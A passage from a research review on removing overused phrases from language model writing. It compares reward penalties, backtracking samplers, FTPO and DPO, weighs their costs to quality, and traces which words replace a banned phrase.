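where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and *k* is the number of penalties that the answer triggers. The program drops a penalty once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks, counselling and short stories. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as quickly at first, until a penalty that explicitly covered it held it back.

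The timing of a penalty matters because training compares each answer's score with the average for 16 answers to the same prompt. With a penalty of 0.5 points for beginning with "Okay", if 12 of the 16 answers do so, the penalty puts those 12 answers 0.125 points below the average and the other four 0.375 above it. If all 16 do, the average drops by the same 0.5 points as each answer, so the penalty has no effect. A tic that already appears in every answer would therefore be very hard to remove this way.

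| Measure | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench creative writing, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| EQ-Bench creative writing, end of training | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Natural, unformulaic counselling replies, late in training | 2.52 | 3.66 |

Much of the benefit at the end of training comes from avoiding a late decline. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have recovered 4.1 of the 5.7 points on EQ-Bench. The scores also come from model judges, including the EQ-Bench grader that Surge AI accuses of rewarding overwriting. Baldo and colleagues show that penalties can limit habits that appear during training, but they had no human baseline, so they can't show whether the remaining habits occur at a human rate.

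They also tried to correct the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the other triggered at least one. They then started training again. The counselling scores still rose and then fell, and most of the habits Dynalize found in the new run differed from the original ones.

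## What suppression costs in quality

A sampler or training run that removes a model's tics can also make its writing worse. Quality includes several properties, and a method can preserve one while damaging another. Most of the evidence comes from Paech and colleagues, who tested each property in this table.

| Property | What damage looks like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and coherence | Misspelled words, broken sentences, changes of tense | GPT-5 scores short stories |
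| Lexical diversity | The same words keep coming back | An index of distinct words and n-grams, with the original model at 100 |
| Stability in long texts | Later chapters repeat themselves or fall apart | Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories of about 30,000 tokens |
| General ability | More wrong answers to unrelated questions | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems) |
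| Use of a banned phrase when needed | An essay on weaving avoids the word "tapestry" | A prompt that demands the phrase |

### Four methods on one model

Paech and colleagues suppressed 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns in gemma-3-12b by four methods: token banning with a logit bias of −100, their backtracking sampler, FTPO and DPO. Each version of the model wrote 1,000 stories from prompts outside the training data. GPT-5 gave the original model's stories 67.8 out of 100.

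With a hard ban, the sampler removed every banned pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than the original model's. The score is the more important result because the ban could have left the model with no sensible way to continue, which apparently didn't happen.

Token banning did the most damage. With 8,000 patterns the score fell to 28, and the stories were repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

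FTPO and DPO trained on identical preference pairs, so their results are easier to compare.

| Version of gemma-3-12b | Suppression rate | Short stories | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 0.590 | 0.888 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 0.559 | 0.876 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 0.565 | 0.880 |
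| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 0.592 | 0.889 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 0.541 | 0.847 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 0.549 | 0.861 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 0.571 | 0.864 |

FTPO did better than DPO on every measure with every list. The gap was widest for long stories, where DPO with 8,000 patterns cut the original score almost in half. Tests on short stories can miss this damage. With 2,000 patterns, DPO's score fell by 7% for short stories but by 29% for long ones, probably because once a model begins to repeat itself, it continues from its own repetitive text.

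The comparison is a little unfair to DPO, however. Paech and colleagues stopped training with both methods once the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones in 85% of cases. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO's writing deteriorated sharply once that share passed 40%, while FTPO could get close to 100% with little harm. The main results therefore show DPO well past the point where it starts to damage the model. They are good evidence that FTPO can suppress more before doing damage, but they don't show how much moderate suppression with DPO would harm quality. With a larger β, as described earlier, DPO kept its writing score almost intact and still removed about three quarters of the banned patterns.

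Paech and colleagues repeated the comparison with 96 prompts from EQ-Bench, and the four methods performed similarly. With so few prompts, the margins of error should be about three times as wide as in the main test.

### Where the abstract is stronger than the results

According to the abstract of the published conference paper by Paech and colleagues, FTPO removes 90% of slop "while maintaining or improving performance" on GSM8K, MMLU and creative writing, but none of the three gemma versions does both. The two that removed at least 90% of the patterns scored lower than the original on MMLU, GSM8K and long stories. The version that matched or beat the original on those three tests removed only 83%.

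The largest drop on MMLU was from 0.590 to 0.559, with 2,000 patterns suppressed. MMLU has about 14,000 questions. If the test used them all, chance would rarely produce a gap much above one percentage point, so the three-point drop is probably real. The 1.2-point drop on GSM8K, which has only about 1,300 problems, could easily be chance.

Suppressing phrases is less clearly the cause of the drop on MMLU. If it were, a longer list would probably do more harm, but MMLU scores rose with the length of the list for both FTPO and DPO. The version with 8,000 patterns also had the lowest suppression rate of the three, so training may have changed it less. Paech and colleagues report one score for each setting, so readers cannot tell how much the results would vary if they trained the same version again.

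The paper's description of DPO doesn't quite match the table either. The text reports a loss of 6 to 15 points in writing quality, but the scores in the table fell by 4.8 to 13.2.

The claim is better supported for Mistral-Small-3.2. FTPO removed 89.5% of a list of 1,000 patterns, while MMLU fell from 0.812 to 0.811 and GSM8K from 0.900 to 0.895. Scores rose from 72.9 to 74.6 for short stories and from 56.0 to 58.4 for long ones.

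Paech and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B more cautiously, and suppression was weaker, with about a third of the banned patterns remaining. Its quality scores all stayed close to the original model's, at 63.2 against 64.3 for short stories and 35.6 against 36.8 for long ones. A gentler method can nearly always protect quality by removing less, so a quality score means little without the suppression rate.

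### When the prompt needs a banned phrase

In the test mentioned earlier, where the prompt demands a banned phrase three times, a soft ban at a strength of 0.4 fully allowed the requested phrases. The same setting removed 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories. Complete suppression requires a hard ban, which also prevents the model from writing "tapestry" when a user asks for it, so the sampler's two best results come from different settings.

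The test is also an easy one, because a direct demand makes the phrase about as likely as it can be. If a phrase's first token has probability *p*, a soft ban of strength *s* changes its odds to

$$10^{-10s}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table converts these odds into the chance that the token survives after the program has gone back to it once.

| Probability of the first token | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.4 |
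|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

The table leaves out the min-p filter, which moves most of these chances closer to 0 or 100%. Even so, at a strength of 0.4 a word usually survives only if the model gives it a probability close to 100%. Many words a reader would want have lower probabilities. A translator may need "tapestry" where "wall hanging" is also possible, and a user may have named a character Elara in an earlier chapter.

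Paech and colleagues say that FTPO also allows banned phrases when the context requires them. This is plausible because FTPO changes the odds less than the soft ban does. In their test of the default settings, training widened the gap between chosen and rejected tokens by an average of 5.2 logits, which divides the odds by about 180, compared with 10,000 for the soft ban. A word with a probability of 99% would still appear about a third of the time after the same shift.

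How much suppression harms quality also depends on which words are listed. Many models' lists would include "containment" and "addendum", and a safety manual or a contract may have no good substitute for either. Paech and colleagues recommend that somebody review every list before use, and warn that suppression could remove features of legitimate dialects and minority styles. For a Nigerian publisher, for example, a list containing "delve" could remove a normal part of the local English.

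### What the scores can miss

The GPT-5 rubric has six criteria: spelling and grammar, formatting faults, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition, and overall quality. Five of the six measure errors, so the rubric is good at detecting a broken model. The score of 28 for token banning is therefore convincing, but a flat score is weaker evidence that quality held up. If the total is a simple average, losing 10% of the marks for overall quality would lower a story's total by less than two points.

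GPT-5 also scored each story on its own, which may hide losses that are obvious in a side-by-side comparison. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for answers to informational questions by adding a ban on something trivial, such as commas, to the prompt. The ban appeared to lower quality by 3.5% when a model judge scored the answers separately, but by 23% when the same judge compared the same model's answers in pairs.

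Side-by-side comparison could exaggerate a difference, but a separate check also found a serious loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues extracted the factual claims from the unrestricted answers and found that only 49.8% of them appeared in the restricted ones. An answer can evidently lose half its facts and still look fine to a judge that never sees the original, and a story with duller descriptions might look fine too.

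The diversity index is also limited because it compares each version with the original model, not with human writing. A score of 95 means less variety than before, but not necessarily less than people have. *SlopBench* found that all 18 models it tested had higher lexical diversity than the human texts in each of four kinds of writing, though this may be partly because many of the human texts were very short. A modest fall in diversity could therefore bring a model closer to human writing. DPO's fall to 74, alongside collapsing story scores, is much easier to interpret as damage.

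The evaluation is also narrow, covering quality only in fiction by three open models of 12 to 70 billion parameters. Paech, the first author, created the benchmark for long stories. That doesn't make the scores wrong, but no outside group has checked them, and no people rated the stories. Paech and colleagues call for tests with human raters and in other kinds of writing.

### Evidence from other kinds of bans

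No one appears to have independently replicated these results. Other developers have adopted FTPO, but to stop repetition loops. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes a short FTPO stage for this purpose. Liquid AI also used it on loops and reports that scores improved "across the board" as a direct result. That improvement is a poor guide to how much banning phrases reduces quality, because a loop prevents a model from reaching an answer and overusing a word like "tapestry" does not.

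Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues provide the closest independent evidence on phrase bans, and it is less encouraging. They put their bans in the prompt and tested seven tuned models with 40 questions. The bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, bullet points, numbered lists, dashes, the word "the", and connectives such as "however". The answers became 14% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model. Ten human evaluators compared 960 pairs of answers from three models without knowing which prompt produced which answer, and found losses of 17% to 47%.

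Banning "the" is far harsher than banning "tapestry", but some of the bans resemble real requests. Telling the most fragile model to leave out conversational openings such as "Certainly!" made its answers about 40% worse. Larger models did no better, with Llama-3.3-70B losing 35% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 losing 26%. All these models are small or old by current standards, so today's best models may lose less.

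The loss seems to come from how the model plans its answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues could predict an answer's length from the model's internal state before it began writing. When they let a model answer freely and then had it rewrite the answer to obey the ban, the rewrite kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when the ban was in the first prompt. Chatbot users may therefore do better to get a full draft before removing the tics.

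This also suggests why backtracking might do less harm than an instruction. The sampler enforces the ban without adding it to the prompt, so the model has no instruction that could lead it to plan a shorter answer. But Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues didn't test any bans that act during sampling, and Paech and colleagues didn't count how much content their stories lost.

There is even less independent evidence on logit bias. Candussio and colleagues tested a token ban on Taboo descriptions, but they reported the share that followed the rules, which doesn't measure how well the descriptions read.

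No-repeat n-gram blocking, a related hard ban, stops a model from writing any sequence of *n* tokens that it has already used in the same text. In tests on Llama-3-70B by Weidmann and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Antislop*, this blocking lowered accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K by at least ten percentage points. The milder DRY sampler left both scores roughly unchanged. A maths solution has to repeat its numbers and terms, so blocking all repetition blocks parts of the correct answer. A banlist of clichés should interfere less, but the result is a reason to be wary of hard bans on ordinary phrases such as "rather than".

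### Designing a better trial

Weidmann and colleagues also ran a blind human evaluation, which phrase suppression lacks. Three annotators judged each of 600 pairs of outputs without knowing which method had produced them. When comparing DRY with no intervention, they preferred DRY for avoiding loops in 48% of cases, preferred no intervention in 7%, and called the rest ties. They found no clear difference in fluency. Agreement was fairly good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers would probably agree less about a slightly awkward substitute for a cliché than about a loop.

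A trial of phrase suppression could use the same design with a few changes, the most important being to compare methods at equal suppression. FTPO removed 92% of the patterns on the shortest list and DPO removed 82%, so a reader comparing their stories would be judging different amounts of change. Researchers could adjust the strength of each method until it removes, say, 80% of the same list, using prompts that aren't in the trial. The hard ban would need a separate comparison because its strength can't be adjusted.

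The trial should include a placebo, like the control in the DRY tests. The placebo would be a sampler that backtracks as often but replaces randomly chosen phrases that nobody considers tics. If readers disliked its output as much as the suppressed output, the harm would come from interrupting the model, and a better banlist wouldn't help.

Each kind of writing needs its own banlist and its own reported result, because a single average can hide large differences. In *SlopBench*, where lower scores are better, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 13.5 for workplace chat and 40.4 for social media posts. A suppression method could similarly harm manuals but not stories, and the good results for stories could hide that harm in the average.

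"No loss" also needs a definition before the trial starts. Suppose researchers count suppression as harmless if readers who express a preference choose the original no more than 55% of the time. If readers in fact have no preference, the number of decided comparisons needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a share above 55%, with a 5% risk of wrongly doing so, is about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times0.5}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2\approx 620$$

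If 45% of comparisons are ties, as they were for loops in the DRY study, each method would need about 1,100 comparisons for each kind of writing, or about 13,500 for three methods and four kinds of writing. Russell and colleagues paid roughly $2.80 per judgement of a short article. If judging a pair costs twice that, the full trial would cost about $76,000, and a trial of one method on two kinds of writing about $13,000.

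Results from smaller trials may be only noise. In the public vote that accompanies *SlopBench*, each of the 18 models took part in 142 to 181 comparisons, and a simulation of equally good models reproduced most of the spread in their ratings. *SlopBench* recommends about 4,500 balanced comparisons for a leaderboard of that size. It also recommends recording exactly which outputs each voter saw, a record its own older votes lack.

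Comparing one pair of stories at a time would still understate the benefit of suppression, because a tic is hard to notice in a single story. Some readers should therefore get ten stories from the original model and ten from the one with its tics suppressed, and say which set they would rather keep reading.

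## What replaces a suppressed phrase

When a method stops a model from writing a phrase, the model may replace it with a fresh description, but it may also use another form of the same word, a misspelling, a near-synonym or the same cliché in other words. The suppression rate doesn't distinguish between these replacements because it counts only what is on the banlist.

### Where the probability goes

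If a ban removes a token with probability $p_b$, the probability of every other token *i* becomes

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i}{1-p_b}$$

The remaining tokens keep the same probabilities relative to each other, so the most likely ones gain the most probability. Suppose a story so far ends with "A candle" and the model has four candidates for the next token, with these invented probabilities.

| Next token | No ban | Ban on "flickered" | Ban on every form of "flicker" |
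|---|---|---|---|
| flickered | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| flickering | 16% | 40% | 0% |
| guttered | 16% | 40% | 67% |
| burned | 8% | 20% | 33% |

Banning "flickered" alone still leaves the two "flicker" forms with a combined share of 40%, down from 76%. Banning both forms makes "guttered" more likely than "flickered" was originally, so "guttered" becomes the new tic if the same context recurs across stories.

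When a phrase has several tokens, its replacement also depends on where the program intervenes. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that writes two letters, each equally likely to be A or B, with a ban on AA. Ideally, the other three outputs would share AA's probability equally. The last column of the table is for a hard ban applied with the backtracking sampler described earlier.

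| Output | No ban | Ideal | Blocking the second A | Going back to the first A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AB | 25% | 33.3% | 50% | 25% |
| BA | 25% | 33.3% | 25% | 37.5% |
| BB | 25% | 33.3% | 25% | 37.5% |

Blocking the second A gives all of AA's probability to AB, even if B would follow A only once in 10,000 times, because the program has already produced the first A and can only continue with the options left. If the program went back to the first A instead, AB would make up only 0.005% of outputs.

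The text that replaces a blocked phrase can be nonsense. Melcer and colleagues gave a small Mistral model 25 writing tasks that each ruled out one vowel. When the program simply blocked the letter, the model often dropped it from words or used a Cyrillic lookalike. With "i" blocked, its instructions for tying a tie gave measurements in "unches". Their own method can go back to an earlier point where the model had several likely options. On a scale of 1 to 3 for how well the outputs kept to the spirit of the rule, human raters gave this method 2.84 and plain blocking 2.32. Few banlists are as restrictive as a ban on a vowel, but a misspelled cliché would get past one in the same way.

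### Other forms of the same word

Translation systems had this problem too. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) trained an English-to-Czech system to accept a list of forbidden words with each sentence. The list contained words that were in the system's first translation but not in a human translation, and the system had to translate the sentence again without them.

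Some replacements were what a user would want. For example, the system replaced "bodyguard", which Czech has borrowed from English, with the Czech phrase *osobní strážce*. But it also replaced *diskusi* ("discussion") with *diskuzi*, an alternative spelling of the same word. In another sentence, it put a quotation mark before a forbidden word. This changed how the word split into tokens, so the word no longer matched the ban.

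Only 9% of the forbidden words appeared in the new translations in exactly the same form, but 34% appeared in some form. A count of exact matches would therefore have missed nearly three quarters of the failures.

Jon and colleagues tried to fix this by training a version of the system on word stems, so that one entry would cover every form of a word. They call it a partial success because the gap between the figures for exact forms and for any form narrowed from 25 percentage points to 17. However, both figures rose, to 22% and 39%, and the gap narrowed because the system repeated more of the forbidden words unchanged. The translations also matched the human ones less closely, with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap, falling from 38.5 to 36.9.

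Current language models are much larger than these translation models and do better, but they fail in a similar way. In the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues, the prompt forbade five words and any word with the same root. With reasoning turned on, gpt-oss-20b broke the rules on about five of the 194 cards, each time by using a related form of a forbidden word, never the exact word.

People make the same mistake. Of the 39 descriptions that human players gave without preparation, 97% avoided the exact forbidden words, but only 82% also avoided related forms. When players had time to think, 97.5% of their descriptions avoided both.

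A ban on stems during generation closes this loophole but can block far too many tokens. One card listed as forbidden the Italian exclamation *per la miseria*, in which *per* means "for" and *la* means "the". The token ban treated *per* and *la* as stems and blocked 2,171 tokens, including unrelated ones that began with the same letters.

### Synonyms and paraphrases

Once a ban covers every form of a word, the model has to use a synonym or describe the thing another way, which can improve the text. Readers of the Taboo descriptions guessed the right word 38% of the time when a program had enforced the ban during generation and 23% of the time when the ban was only in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that enforced bans led to less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while instructions made the model overcautious. The study was small, though, and some descriptions written under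 enforced bans revealed the answer, which could explain part of the difference if readers saw any of them.

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) blocks a model's preferred token at the start of a word. It reports that models can work around this in ordinary language but not in code, where a keyword such as "return" has no substitute.

A model can also stop using forbidden words without changing its style. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examines an AI companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and named particular words to avoid. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer in its replies than in texts it wrote about itself, where the instruction didn't apply, though the difference may partly reflect the two kinds of writing. Ellipses, which the instructions also forbade, still appeared in 13% of its responses to users. The result comes from one open model, but it suggests that a banlist can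 remove almost all uses of the words it names and still leave prose that readers find overwrought.

### Profiling the model again

Paech and colleagues designed their pipeline to look for replacement tics. It profiles a model, compiles a banlist, has the model write new stories under the ban, and profiles those stories. According to notes in the settings file, the second profile can add phrases to the list, and extra rounds catch slop that "emerges after the initial set is banned".

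However, the published settings for gemma-3-12b set the number of additions after the first round to zero, so the program would profile the model again but ban nothing new. The notes suggest that Paech and colleagues had reason to expect replacement tics, but they give no count of the phrases that emerged.

The FTPO-trained gemma's fingerprint was closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's. This suggests that replacement was limited, and it is some evidence against one-for-one swaps. The fingerprint comes from the trained model's own stories, so a new name that replaced "Elara" at thousands of times the human rate should have appeared near the top.

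The fingerprint comparison can't settle the matter, because the fingerprint is the same kind of list as the banlist. It would miss a shift to a new sentence pattern, or a cliché that the model now words in forty different ways, if each version were too rare to make the list. The comparison also uses ranks, so a word used at 50 times the human rate counts the same as one used at 5,000 times if both rank first. And the trained model could have moved away from other models by losing the words it shared with them, without acquiring the habits of human authors.

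A better test would use a full frequency profile and include habits that the banlist couldn't contain. This matters because, in Graphite's study, GPT's total number of tells stayed nearly the same between two versions even though many of the individual tells changed.

### "Delve" among scientists

Authors have also dropped words once readers learned to associate them with ChatGPT. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in the abstracts of 1,294,653 arXiv preprints posted from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked in the first quarter of 2024. Researchers published several papers about such words that March and April, and the use of these two began to fall almost immediately. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to rise.

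Other researchers had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which may use these words less. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later drop. The timing supports their explanation of how the decline began, though newer models could have contributed to the rest.

They suggest that "significant" escaped suppression because it is too common to arouse suspicion. It had also received less publicity. Their earlier paper, which identified "significant" as a marker, had 11 citations when they checked, compared with 87 and 58 for two papers that had identified words such as "intricate" and "pivotal".

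Authors who dropped "delve" may have kept using models. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes authors abandoning well-known markers from March and April 2024, while estimates of model use continued to grow through the year. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that model use in biomedical abstracts rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025.

But none of this shows which words replaced "delve". "Significant" was already rising before "delve" fell, and the two words don't mean the same thing. "Explore", "examine" and "investigate" would be better candidates. Kousha and Thelwall found that use of "delve" grew by 1,360% between 2022 and 2024, while use of "investigate" grew by 8.9%. These are annual figures, so the early peak hides any change after April. Monthly counts of all four words would be more informative.

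### Measuring substitution

To measure what replaces a suppressed phrase, researchers should compare outputs from before and after suppression, using the same prompts, settings and length limits for both. Otherwise, a change in the prompt can look like a new tic. *Where the Evidence Lives* reports that 99.5% of an AI companion's 184 entries about itself began with one of two stock phrases. The researchers first attributed this to the model's own habits, then found that the prompt had given both phrases as examples.

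The next step is to compare the frequencies of all words, phrases and sentence patterns in the two sets, and group those with similar meanings. Researchers should choose the groups before they look at the suppressed outputs, so that they don't simply pick whatever rose. If $f_b$ is the frequency of the banned phrase and $f_j$ is the frequency of each neighbour in its group, the share of the lost frequency that the neighbours gained is

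$$T=\frac{\sum_j\left(f_j^{\text{after}}-f_j^{\text{before}}\right)}{f_b^{\text{before}}-f_b^{\text{after}}}$$

The calculation needs actual frequencies because percentage changes can be misleading. Kousha and Thelwall found 37,534 papers that mentioned "delve" in 2024, so if their growth figures count papers, its 1,360% rise added about 35,000 papers. If 400,000 papers had mentioned "investigate" in 2022 (an invented figure), its 8.9% rise would have added about as many.

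### Harmless variety or a new tic

The next table uses invented counts to show why *T* isn't enough. It gives the number of uses in 1,000 stories by people and by a model before suppression, then the results of two suppression methods.

| Phrase | People | Before | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "barely above a whisper" (banned) | 5 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| "barely audible" | 10 | 20 | 25 | 260 |
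| "in a low voice" | 90 | 40 | 95 | 40 |
| "murmured" | 130 | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| "softly" | 180 | 80 | 180 | 80 |
| Whole group | 415 | 600 | 460 | 460 |

Both methods cut the banned phrase by 95%, or 380 uses, while its neighbours gain 240, so *T* is 63%. Phrases outside the group may have replaced the other 37%, or the model may have described quiet voices less often. Both methods bring the group's total down to the same level, close to the human one.

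Method A spreads the gain over several phrases, and three of the four neighbours end up close to their human frequencies, so the added variety is harmless. With Method B, the whole gain goes to "barely audible", which the model now uses 26 times as often as people do, so the ban has replaced one tic with another.

The most useful figures are therefore each neighbour's over-representation ratio after suppression and the share of the total gain that went to a single phrase, which is 42% for Method A and 100% for Method B. The number of unrelated prompts that produce the phrase is also useful. If most of the 260 uses of "barely audible" came from a few stories about a sick child, the phrase might suit those stories and not be a tic.

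For character names, *T* is always close to 100%, because a character who isn't named Elara still needs a name. Only the distribution of the new names is informative. In the earlier "Princess" example, banning "Elara" left "Nadia" with a probability of 73%, so Nadia would become the overused name wherever that context recurred. FTPO is meant to prevent this, and counting the names before and after training would directly test whether it does.

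Some of these differences will be due to chance. Researchers can estimate how many by running the unmodified model twice on the same prompts and comparing the outputs in the same way. If "barely audible" appears 20 times in one run and 35 in the other, a rise to 35 after suppression could easily be chance, but a rise to 260 clearly isn't.

Frequencies also can't show whether a replacement fits its sentence. "Guttered" suits a candle about to go out, but it would be wrong for one burning steadily, even if the model used the word as often as people do. Someone has to read a sample of the replacements in context. Wu and colleagues' measure of unneeded uses would apply to them as it does to the original tic.
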